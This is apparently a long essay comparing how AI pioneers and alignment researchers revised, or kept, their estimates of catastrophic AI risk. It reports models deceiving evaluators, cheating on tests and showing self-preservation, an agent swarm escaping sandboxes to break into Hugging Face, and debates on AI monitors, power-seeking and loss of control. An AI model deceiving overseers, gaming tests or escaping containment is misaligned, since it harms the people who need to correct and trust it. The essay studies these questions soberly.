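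Bengio considered two possibilities. System 2 reasoning might need no new principle, in which case companies could reach it by spending more. Or it might need one, and he and other researchers were already working on candidates. Since either could bring human-level AI sooner than he had expected, he concluded that he had to change his estimate radically. By August 2023, he writes, he was 90% confident that it would arrive within 5 to 20 years.

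In the autumn of 2023, Bengio agreed with the journalist Garrison Lovely that his timeline for human-level AI had shortened from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Suppose he was 90% confident in each range and split the other 10% evenly between earlier and later dates. His estimated chance of human-level AI within 20 years would then have risen from 5% to 95%. If the risk conditional on human-level AI were unchanged, the total risk over that period would be 19 times higher.

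He described the effect to Lovely as "one plus one equals two". Russell had convinced him that nobody knew how to make such AI safe, and he concluded from GPT-4 that it might come within five years. He said that five or ten years earlier he might have answered that people would simply build machines to do what they wanted. So his estimate of the risk if such AI were built had also risen, but much of that increase probably came in 2019, when he raised no public alarm.

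Bengio's concern kept rising as he read more. During the winter and spring he realised that someone could turn a harmless-looking model to malicious use with a few instructions or a little extra training, at almost no cost. AutoGPT, a program that used a language model to pursue a goal by acting on the internet, showed that a chatbot could easily become an agent. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Most of the traceable change in Hinton's view concerns the timeline, while Bengio also reports learning things about the danger itself.

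In March 2023 Bengio signed the petition for a pause that Hinton declined to sign. He told TIME that August that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". If so, their reversals are stronger evidence than if one had persuaded the other. The reversals weren't fully independent, since both men were reacting to the same few chatbots, and in his essay Bengio credits a talk by Hinton for the argument that digital systems share knowledge far faster than people can. But Hinton gave that talk in May, after Bengio had gone public, so it can't have prompted Bengio's initial change of mind.

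Bengio had reason to expect such surprises. He told Ford in 2018 that the breakthroughs in speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and Go had all been unexpected. He had been amazed in 2014 when a network wrote captions for pictures, and would have said a year earlier that it couldn't be done so soon. Someone whose field keeps moving faster than he predicts should probably start predicting faster progress, and Bengio could have done so before ChatGPT.

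### Motivated reasoning

Bengio's 2023 essay partly explains why he set the risk aside. He says he was "somehow looking the other way" about misuse and catastrophe. He adds that people want to see themselves as good, that it is painful to think one's work may be destructive, and that human nature leads "us" to brush such thoughts aside. But he also writes that he believed the arguments for discounting the risk, which were common among AI researchers and remained so.

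He is much blunter in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), a letter he published in the online magazine Transformer that October. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", he writes, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing the work he loved. He says he minimised his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find fixes in time.

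In both the 2023 and 2026 accounts, Bengio knew about the arguments for years, thought the danger was far off, and changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. The accounts differ on why he thought the danger was far off. In the 2023 account, it was mainly a belief he shared with his field, and his feelings made it comfortable. In the 2026 account, his feelings came first, and he held the belief because he needed it.

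Bengio's explanation changed gradually. In autumn 2023 he told Lovely that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". In January 2026 he described motivated cognition, in which people don't let thoughts arise if they threaten their self-image, and said he had experienced his own research this way (Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*). That April he told Robert Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that dangerous AI was so distant that people could enjoy its benefits first. He said his motive wasn't money, but that he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work.

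Nobody has found new evidence since 2023 about what Bengio was thinking in 2019. He may have become more honest with himself, which can take years when the truth is unflattering, or he may have settled on a simpler story through retelling it. In the letter, unlike in the essay, he asks employees of the leading AI companies to consider whether they are deceiving themselves. A confession normally deserves some extra belief because it reflects badly on the person making it, but saying that he once deceived himself also helps his case.

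Bengio's memory of his earlier views can be checked against what he said at the time. When Wiblin reminded him of the word "ridiculous" from the New York Times interview, Bengio correctly recalled that he had been talking about the Terminator scenario, but he said he made such remarks mainly because he believed the danger was far in the future. The newspaper had printed a different reason, about projecting human psychology onto machines, and didn't mention dates. His recollection has some basis, since he did say "not for tomorrow" on Facebook six months later. He seems to have had several reasons and to now remember mainly the timeline, which later turned out to matter most.

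His timeline is another example. He now recalls that he expected human-level AI in decades to centuries, but when Ford asked for his best guess in 2018, he refused to give one. He ruled out the next few years, but otherwise said "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue". He may well have had a rough range in mind, but having no clue should mean allowing some chance of an early date, and a person who took that chance seriously would have had a reason to worry in 2018.

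He may also be too hard on himself. Someone who was merely minimising Russell's argument would hardly have pressed LeCun to answer it in public, or have written that it was not too early to start thinking about these issues. (In the 2019 interview Bengio told the Times that he was good at reasoning and had a bad memory, which was why he liked mathematics.)

His account of the sequence of events is therefore fairly trustworthy, and the essay is the better source for it because he wrote it within months. His explanation of his motives is a plausible hypothesis that draws on inside knowledge but that he can't check. Many people with less at stake also thought that human-level AI was far away, so his love of the work can't fully explain his belief, though it may explain why he didn't examine the belief more closely.

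Motivated reasoning also doesn't explain the timing well. Bengio loved his work as much in December 2022 as in 2019, so if that had been the only reason for his view, he could have gone on finding faults in ChatGPT. He told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion and that he needed a second emotion, love for his children. But he had grown-up children in 2019 too. The evidence was new in 2022 and 2023, and it most likely made the danger seem too near for him to avoid thinking about his family.

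Wiblin was uneasy about this way of explaining beliefs. Critics tell people like him that they have read too much science fiction or want to feel that their safety work is important, and he finds this unpersuasive and frustrating. Bengio agreed that one has to answer opponents' arguments one by one, and said he had tried to do so himself. For a while he hoped somebody would reassure him, so he talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but they didn't convince him.

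### An AI without goals

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025). He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he had created it in response to evidence that the most advanced models were developing dangerous behaviours, including deception, hacking and self-preservation.

He traces these behaviours to the way companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals and generally want to survive, and it picks up some of those patterns. Developers then reward it for completing tasks and for giving answers that human raters like. A model can flatter or fool raters, so one that does well in training may have learned to please them rather than tell the truth. Training can also favour self-preservation through instrumental convergence, even though no developer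 asked for it.

LawZero's alternative is "Scientist AI". The idea, as Bengio put it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". An ordinary language model learns to predict what a person would write next. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its developers would separate reliable facts in the training data, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, from records of what people said. The system would then look for the best explanation of why people said those things. If a thousand people write that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model learns to write that too, whereas a Scientist AI should conclude that they hold a false belief.

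Bengio argues that such a system would have no goals, just as a weather model has no goal of causing or preventing rain. Developers could first use it to supervise ordinary AI agents. Before an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action does harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high. Current monitoring systems do a similar job, but they are often language models themselves and may have the same faults as the agents they monitor.

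More recently he has extended the plan to agents. A developer could ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then have a machine carry out the best one. That would make Scientist AI more useful but give up the simplest argument for its safety, that it doesn't act. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can provide the same guarantees for the agent. Those guarantees cover harm an AI does because of goals nobody intended, but not harm a person tells it to do.

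Bengio also claimed that a Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that they were too absorbed in competing with one another to consider a different approach, and admitted that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. One commenter on the Wiblin interview argued that an army whose AI simply shoots would have an advantage over an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim. Businesses face a milder version of the same choice. Another commenter expected that many people would ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without asking whether doing so was safe.

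### Confidence and alarm in 2026

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He attributed this mostly to about eight months of mathematical work, in which he turned his intuitions into precise conditions that would guarantee safety. In the October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that there was a path to AI that remains under human control.

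Yet in September he had warned that humanity was "losing control" of AI, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported. He also said there was a reason the companies themselves were saying so. He was speaking after OpenAI disclosed that in July a swarm of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. The letter contains the same warning in his own words and a call to slow down.

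Bengio is confident that a safe method exists or soon will, but alarmed that the leading companies aren't using one. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he writes that this misbehaviour comes from the path companies have chosen, so it will probably get worse as models improve. But he says it is "not inevitable" and that a different way of training could correct it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that superhuman AI has a 30% chance of escaping human control if developers build it by current methods and a 1% chance if they use a safe one. If there is a 10% chance that they use the safe one, the overall risk is

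0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 27.1%

which is hardly better than 30%. If the chance of their using it rises to 90%, the risk falls to 3.9%. A researcher who has just proved that the safe method works can therefore be delighted with the proof and still frightened about the next few years. His timeline gives no comfort either. The United Nations record of a Security Council meeting in September 2025 has him saying that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years.

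Bengio's statement to Wiblin in April 2026 fits less well. He said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a way to avoid loss of control. But that makes loss of control less likely only if people use it, and in October he wrote that neither the United States, China nor any company was prepared to build AI safely, and that he didn't expect enough regulation in time. That seems to make loss of control one of the most likely risks again, unless he thinks dictatorship has become more likely too. He has long worried about both, and argued on Facebook in 2019 that no person, company or AI should have too much power.

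LawZero's prospects improved in September, when the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (about US$216 million). That is several times what it had raised before, but training a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions. Bengio says he also lacks time and people. In November he was still warning of haste, as CBS News reported in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

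His confidence in Scientist AI deserves the same suspicion that he now directs at his earlier views. He has founded an organisation on the idea, spends nearly all his time outside policy work on it, and needs governments and recruits to believe in it. He admits that most researchers who focus on catastrophic risk don't share his optimism. In 2023, he acknowledged that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

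This time, other people can check more of the reasoning. He has since published a formal safety argument for the version that only makes predictions, so mathematicians can look for errors and engineers can ask whether a real system would meet its conditions. LawZero also plans to train small models with its method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If the new models are no more honest than the ordinary ones, or much less capable, that will be evidence against the idea, whatever Bengio's motives are.

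## Why did other deep learning pioneers not change their minds?

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio and wasn't alarmed. He has known both men for decades. In 1987 he joined Hinton's Toronto lab for a year, and in 2003 the three worked out a plan to revive interest in neural networks, which LeCun called "a deliberate conspiracy" in *Architects of Intelligence*. In October 2026 he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

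He held much the same view in 2018. He told Martin Ford that human-level AI was inevitable but might take 50 or 100 years. Machines would first have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and he expected other obstacles after that. He did not believe in a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a rat to far beyond people in a month or so, because every physical process eventually runs into limits. He worried more about economic disruption and a few companies holding too much power.

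LeCun makes three main claims: language models won't reach human-level intelligence, intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and engineers will make AI safe step by step. The first is mostly about when human-level AI will arrive, and the other two are about how dangerous it would be if it were built.

### Are language models a dead end?

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, which works because a language has a finite number of words. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google executive James Manyika, LeCun explains that nobody knows how to do the same for video. There are too many possible next frames, and the earlier frames don't determine how each leaf on a tree will move.

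LeCun's alternative is to train one network to summarise a scene, leaving out unpredictable details, and another to predict how the summary will change. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Such a "world model" predicts what would follow from a possible action in the present situation, so a machine can search for a series of actions that achieves a given goal. He says that a pure language model does no such search, and that systems which generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive version of it.

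He also thinks text contains too little information. At a conference in Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Rough numbers show what he means. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes per second, the child has taken in

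16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

A model that trains on 30 trillion word fragments of about four bytes each takes in 120 trillion bytes, about as much data as a child takes in through sight, though a person would need thousands of lifetimes to read that much text. However, most of the child's visual data is repetitive, since each moment looks much like the last. Children born blind grow up just as intelligent, so that amount of visual data can't be essential.

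LeCun concludes that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models (quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). In April he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

Yann LeCun has underestimated language models before. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could answer when asked what happens to the object.

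Mathematics is a harder case for him. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) list the year's results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow, followed in September, and Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no understanding, but this limits the proofs' value to mathematicians without showing that AI is weak at mathematics.

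In Seoul in October, LeCun had already said that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026). He has a principled reason, which is that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and learn from them. It can't do this with most questions about the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, adds in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) that Alpöge guided the AI for months, so it didn't find the proof alone.

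But mathematics and software are a large exception. AI research consists mostly of the two, and so does hacking. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports LeCun's point that machines can't yet do what a 10-year-old can, but an AI doesn't need to be able to do household tasks to break into a computer. Language models could also help researchers find the better design that he thinks is missing.

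He is trying to find that design himself. In November 2025 he told Meta he was leaving after 12 years, and he raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds world models. He told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In an October 2024 talk, he said it would take years, if not a decade, to get everything in his proposed design to work. If that design leads to human-level AI, as he hopes, his timeline has also shortened a great deal since 2018.

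Shorter timelines worried Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun. If the chance that superhuman AI would be dangerous is close to zero, the overall risk stays close to zero however soon it arrives. The laureates therefore disagree mainly about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous, and a better language model can't settle that.

### Would a smarter machine want to take over?

LeCun told Ford that the desire to take over the world is "correlated with testosterone", not with intelligence, and that American politics had plenty of examples. Even if he is right that intelligence and the desire for power are uncorrelated, some intelligent machines would still want power, as some intelligent people do, and their intelligence would make them better at getting it.

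Ford replied with Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI needs no wish for power to be dangerous, only a goal that it pursues in a harmful way. LeCun found it unrealistic that people smart enough to build such a machine would tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. When Ford said that the paper clips were only a cartoonish example, LeCun gave the better answer that the argument assumes designers fix a machine's goals in advance, whereas people learn most of their values. Parents teach children right from wrong, and he saw no reason why developers couldn't do the same with machines.

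This is a fair reply to the paper-clip story, and developers do now shape their models' behaviour largely through training. But a child is born with social instincts, and parents are stronger and wiser than the child for years. A machine has only the inclinations its training produces, and it may learn to behave as its trainers want without sharing their values. Parents also fail sometimes, and society usually survives because one badly raised person can do only limited damage. That might not be true of a superhuman AI with many copies.

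By 2026 LeCun was describing future AI systems as a staff of research assistants. He told Manyika that they might be better than people at solving problems, but "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs brilliant PhD students. People often take orders from someone less intelligent because the boss controls their pay or their degree, and because the law would stop them from taking over the lab. LeCun would need to explain what plays that role for machines. He also acknowledges that PhD students, unlike the AI systems, are supposed to become independent eventually.

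### Will engineers solve safety along the way?

In 2018 LeCun compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about brakes and seat belts before anyone has invented the engine, which he said is much harder to invent. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a statement in which he says AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aircraft did. He says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. He compares the debate to discussing "the sex of angels", because he thinks it is pointless until someone has a halfway credible design.

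Aircraft became safe because crashes were visible and limited in scale, so investigators could study the wreckage and change every other plane of the same type. An AI that escaped control might hide the fault or resist repair, and a single failure might be too large to recover from. LeCun answers that progress will be gradual, so weaker systems will fail first and in smaller ways. That is plausible, but gradual progress only helps if developers learn from the small failures.

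The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the kind of small failure LeCun has in mind. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Better sandboxes probably would have prevented the break-in. But Stuart Russell warned about harm from a machine that is only doing its task, and LeCun's description fits that warning better than it fits the Terminator. LeCun also said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, it isn't very reassuring that such incidents are "totally preventable".

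He doesn't think current models are safe by design, either. In a 2025 talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he wanted systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In a podcast of May 2026, he called language models intrinsically unsafe because they can't predict the consequences of their actions, according to Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. (In Seoul he was more relaxed, and said that fine-tuning can stop them from giving dangerous answers. A dangerous answer may be easier to prevent than a dangerous action.)

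His alternative, which he presented at Harvard in LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, is a machine that plans with a world model. Suppose a household robot has to make tea. It predicts the result of each possible plan and chooses the one that

minimises the distance from "the tea is on the table", subject to predicted harm = 0 at every step

If the quickest plan would swing a kettle over a toddler's head, the robot rejects it. The robot applies the safety condition when it chooses a plan, whereas a language model has only learned from examples to avoid bad outputs and may fail when a request is unlike those examples. But somebody has to define harm, and the world model has to predict it. The robot ignores any harm that the definition leaves out, so Russell's objection to fixed objectives applies here too.

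This is close to Bengio's plan for a predictor that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Both men think companies build agents by an unsafe method. Unlike LeCun, Bengio is frightened about what might happen before anyone adopts a safer one.

LeCun has another reason not to be frightened. He told Ford that if people can build a general AI, they can probably also build a specialised one to destroy it, as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. But by the same analogy, an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to kill them. The defenders would also have to build their specialised AI in time and keep control of it.

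LeCun does fear closed AI. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the concentration of power through proprietary systems was a much bigger danger than everything else. Bengio also worries about concentrated power, but LeCun thinks that people who want to restrict access to AI for safety are making it worse. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press. The comparison fits chatbots better than agents, because agents can act on knowledge as well as spread it.

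### Sutton, Schmidhuber, Ng and Jordan

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the host summarizes his reason, which is that these models can't learn on the job and no amount of scaling would fix that.

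But Sutton doesn't expect people to stay in charge. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride. In 2023, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. He also opposes centralised control based on fear, and wants people and AI systems to cooperate as people do with one another.

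Sutton and LeCun can both be listed as sceptics about AI risk, but they disagree about what will happen. LeCun thinks AI is very unlikely to take over, while Sutton thinks it will probably succeed humanity and that this needn't be bad. Better evidence that AI can escape control should therefore worry LeCun, but it may only confirm what Sutton expects. One can reply to Sutton that an inevitable event may still be terrible, and that cooperation between people depends partly on no one being vastly more powerful than everyone else. Those objections are more about values and politics than neural networks.

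Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the 1990s helped invent a neural network that became widely used for speech and text, falls somewhere between the two. He told the Guardian in May 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence and lose interest in people, who would go on benefiting from the tools it developed. He thought nobody could stop this or should fear it. But an AI that is indifferent to people could still harm them, just as people with nothing against ants destroy their nests when they build.

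Andrew Ng, who did early work on training networks with graphics chips, thinks the danger is small. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After a conversation with Hinton in June 2023, he wrote that they both thought AI models understand the world, but he didn't adopt Hinton's fear of extinction. That October he accused large technology companies of encouraging that fear so that regulation would hold back open-source competitors. Ng's and Schmidhuber's statements from 2023 don't show how either man would explain the agents and proofs of 2026, so they are weaker evidence of an unchanged view than LeCun's.

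Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, is a more recent example. In October 2026 he told Libération that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" (in English in Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). As early as 2019 he objected to the term "artificial intelligence", which he thought would cause hysteria. He describes the young people at AI companies who warn about extinction as naive and often not engineers. Even if that is true, it can't explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio.

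### What separates the three laureates?

| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | To predict text really well, they have to understand it | Scaling them up can bring progress on deliberate reasoning | Useful, but no path to human-level intelligence |
| The brain | Much worse than digital networks at sharing knowledge | Its deliberate reasoning was the main thing networks lacked | Learns about the physical world in a way machines can't yet match |
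| Employer in 2023 | Google, until May | University of Montreal | Meta and New York University |
| Timeline | Perhaps 20 years, perhaps 5 (2023) | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence (2023) | 50 or 100 years (2018); years, if not a decade, for his own design (2024) |
| Conditional risk | No figure, but his best guess is that AI will take over | No figure, but serious unless developers change their methods | No figure, but apparently close to zero |

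Hinton and LeCun's most important disagreement may be about how neural networks compare with the brain. Hinton considers digital intelligence superior because copies of a network can quickly share what they learn. LeCun points to how much a baby learns from watching and concludes that machines still lack something basic. Both could be right, since a network may be better than a brain at sharing knowledge but worse at acquiring it.

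The pioneers' views of language models don't fully explain who changed their minds. Ng agreed with Hinton that the models understand the world but still thought extinction far-fetched, while Sutton rejects language models and expects AI to succeed humanity anyway. Employment doesn't explain it well either. Hinton changed his mind while he worked at Google, and LeCun didn't change his after he left Meta, although he then founded a company whose pitch to investors depends on language models being a dead end.

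Three people are too few to show why LeCun did not change his mind. Suppose twenty traits have nothing to do with views on AI risk, and each has a 50% chance of applying to each man. On average, five of the twenty will set LeCun apart from the other two by chance, and each could be mistaken for an explanation. The real differences are also hard to separate, because a person's opinion of language models affects his timeline, and his opinion of the brain may affect both.

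### Entrenched, or unmoved for a reason?

LeCun may be entrenched. He has made much the same case for eight years, while AI has improved enormously, and his failed prediction about the table did not visibly reduce his confidence. He also tends to explain his opponents' views by their psychology, which may give him little reason to listen to their arguments. He told Forlini that effective altruists at AI labs, members of a movement that takes extinction risk seriously, suffer from "paranoia", and he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded".

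Alternatively, the evidence that moved Hinton and Bengio may not have been relevant to LeCun's reasons. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, he told Ford that the Turing test was too easy to trick and that language was only a by-product of intelligence. He said orangutans are almost as smart as people and have no language. ChatGPT came close to meeting Bengio's standard for understanding language, but LeCun had set a different standard, which a fluent chatbot didn't meet.

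He also made a good forecast when he told Ford that AI would not put radiologists out of work even if it became better at detecting tumours. He was closer to the truth than Hinton. He now concedes that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding.

The second reading fits his confidence about safety less well than it fits his doubts about language models, which he stated in advance and which chatbots didn't directly test. Agents that break out of a sandbox are relevant to the claim that engineers will keep up. He attributes the break-in to bad sandboxes and doesn't say how many such failures would change his mind.

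LeCun's forecasts about machines are easier to check. On the May podcast he predicted that the industry would recognise the need for a different approach by early 2027. If companies do turn to world models, he will have been right about the technology, though not necessarily about the danger. If instead a robot running on a language model learns to clear the table in a kitchen it has never seen, and he then denies that this was ever a meaningful test, it will be much harder to believe that he isn't entrenched.

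## Which alignment researchers became more optimistic, and why?

While Hinton and Bengio became more worried as AI systems improved, some people who had spent years on alignment became less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an overview from early 2026, opens with two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Alex Turner, Matthew Barnett and Jan Leike are also well-known optimists, but it is less clear how much any of them changed their views.

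### Who changed, and by how much?

Garriga-Alonso had worked in AI safety since at least 2022, at the non-profits Redwood Research and FAR.AI. In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) describes himself as "fairly convinced" that developers are already getting models to do what they intend. He gives no earlier probability, so the main evidence of his previous view is his choice to work on the problem, along with remarks such as his comment that models cheat in training far less than he would have expected.

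He published the post in November 2025, and his change of mind led him to leave his job in December. But he told Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, that things would be in terrible shape if every safety researcher quit, and that Anthropic's people should keep going.

Dalrymple made the largest change that anyone has put in numbers. He ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which assumed that nobody could trust a powerful AI. The plan was to seal such a system off and let out only answers that come with mathematical proofs. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from 2026, his estimate of doom was in the seventies in 2022 and is now under 5%. (The AI model Fable 5 wrote the introduction that gives these figures, and it warns readers that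 Dalrymple's thesis flatters it.)

Since GPT-2 came out in 2019, Dalrymple has talked to each new model to judge whether it was getting wise. He began to think so only in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He says the evidence is so empirical "that I can't even transfer" it, and tells listeners not to change their minds just because he is convinced.

Using the midpoints of his January figures, 45% and 6.5%, the odds of extinction fell from 45:55 to 6.5:93.5, a factor of about 12. To justify that drop, what he saw would have to be about 12 times as probable if AI will not cause extinction as if it will, which is a likelihood ratio of 12. A model with good values would sound wise in conversation, but so would a model that had only learned what wise-sounding people approve of. If the first would impress him 95% of the time and the second 90% (both numbers are invented), one conversation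 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. He would need more than 40 independent conversations to reach 12, and conversations with the same few models aren't independent. He may have seen something that an imitator wouldn't produce, but other people can't check that.

His 5% also doesn't include biological humans gradually losing power to AI, which he thinks is "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. Anyone who counts that loss as a catastrophe can't simply adopt his figure.

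Dalrymple lowered his estimate while he was still at ARIA, before he left to work on "alignment with awakening", an attempt to cultivate wisdom in AI systems. The new project therefore can't have caused the change, though it now gives him a reason not to raise his estimate again.

Turner began working on alignment around 2018, as a doctoral student. He proved theorems showing that the best strategy for most goals tends to involve gaining power, which seemed to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he rejects much of the reasoning behind that work. He regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the theorems, which he attributes to a mistaken idea about reward. He had become more optimistic because he no longer accepted arguments that had made him pessimistic, but he gives no probability and says he isn't arguing that alignment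 is easy. He still worried about misuse by governments, the concentration of power, and people who turn models into agents and give them large projects. He published the core of his argument in 2022, before he joined Google DeepMind.

Barnett is harder to classify, because his summary of his views shows that he is not very worried but includes no earlier estimate to show whether he used to be. He has been around the effective altruism movement for about ten years and thinks that AIs with the wrong values would probably take jobs, trade and campaign for legal rights instead of overthrowing governments. He would be fairly content for such AIs to control part of the future, as he is for human children who don't share his values. His optimism is therefore partly moral, like Richard Sutton's. He wrote the summary when GPT-4 was still among the best models. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up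 that aims to automate work, and someone in the movement then publicly called him a sellout. He wrote the summary before he co-founded the company, which counts against that charge, although having a company has probably made it harder for him to revise his views.

There is no record of Leike ever being a pessimist. He has worked on alignment for about ten years, at DeepMind, OpenAI and, since 2024, Anthropic. He first wrote about his optimism in 2022, and in 2023, while at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls becoming nervous in early 2025 because models with more trial-and-error training were cheating on tests and deceiving their evaluators. He wrote an internal memo which, he says, "didn't age well". By January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever, so this was a few months of worry rather than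 a reversal. His optimism predates his job at Anthropic, but his newest evidence comes largely from his own team's tests of Anthropic's models.

Quintin Pope may have been optimistic all along, so he should not count as a reversal. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) answers an interview with Yudkowsky, a founder of the field who thinks AI is nearly certain to end humanity. In it, Pope introduced himself as an "alignment insider" who put the chance of doom at around 5%. This figure should not be read alongside Dalrymple's as a second, independent drop to 5%. Pope also influenced Turner, who credits conversations with him for the argument about reward and based part of the 2024 essay on a draft Pope co-wrote.

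| | Earlier view | Later view | Reversal? | Job or project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | Worth working on alignment; no figure | Existing methods will probably be enough (2025) | Yes, of unknown size | Left his job a month afterwards |
| Dalrymple | In the seventies (2022), then 40–50% | 5–8%, then under 5% (2026) | Yes | Left ARIA for a new project afterwards |
| Turner | Power-seeking is a central danger; no figure | Many standard arguments are unsound (2024) | Yes, about the arguments | Joined Google DeepMind after the first essay |
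| Barnett | No estimate in his summary | AIs with the wrong values would mostly trade and cooperate | Unclear | Co-founded a start-up afterwards |
| Leike | Optimistic (2022), nervous (early 2025) | More optimistic than ever (2026) | No | Joined Anthropic between the two posts |
| Pope | About 5% (2023) | | No | |

### Does a trained system want its reward?

Turner's first target is a claim in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward, and that a clever enough system would then take control of the reward signal itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misunderstands what reward does. In the simplest version of the training method, after the system has acted,

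change in connection strengths = step size × reward × direction that makes that action more probable

A reward of 3 changes the network three times as much as a reward of 1 does, and a reward of 0 doesn't change it at all. Reward is therefore a setting in the training algorithm that determines how strongly a habit forms, and the network doesn't have to receive it as information.

To explain the difference, Turner imagines an agent that developers reward whenever it eats pizza. Afterwards it can choose between pizza without reward and reward without pizza. He calls it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses the reward, which nothing in the formula guarantees. The algorithm can only strengthen actions the agent has already taken, so an agent that has never tampered with its reward has never been trained to do so. By the time it is clever enough to try, it may care about something else.

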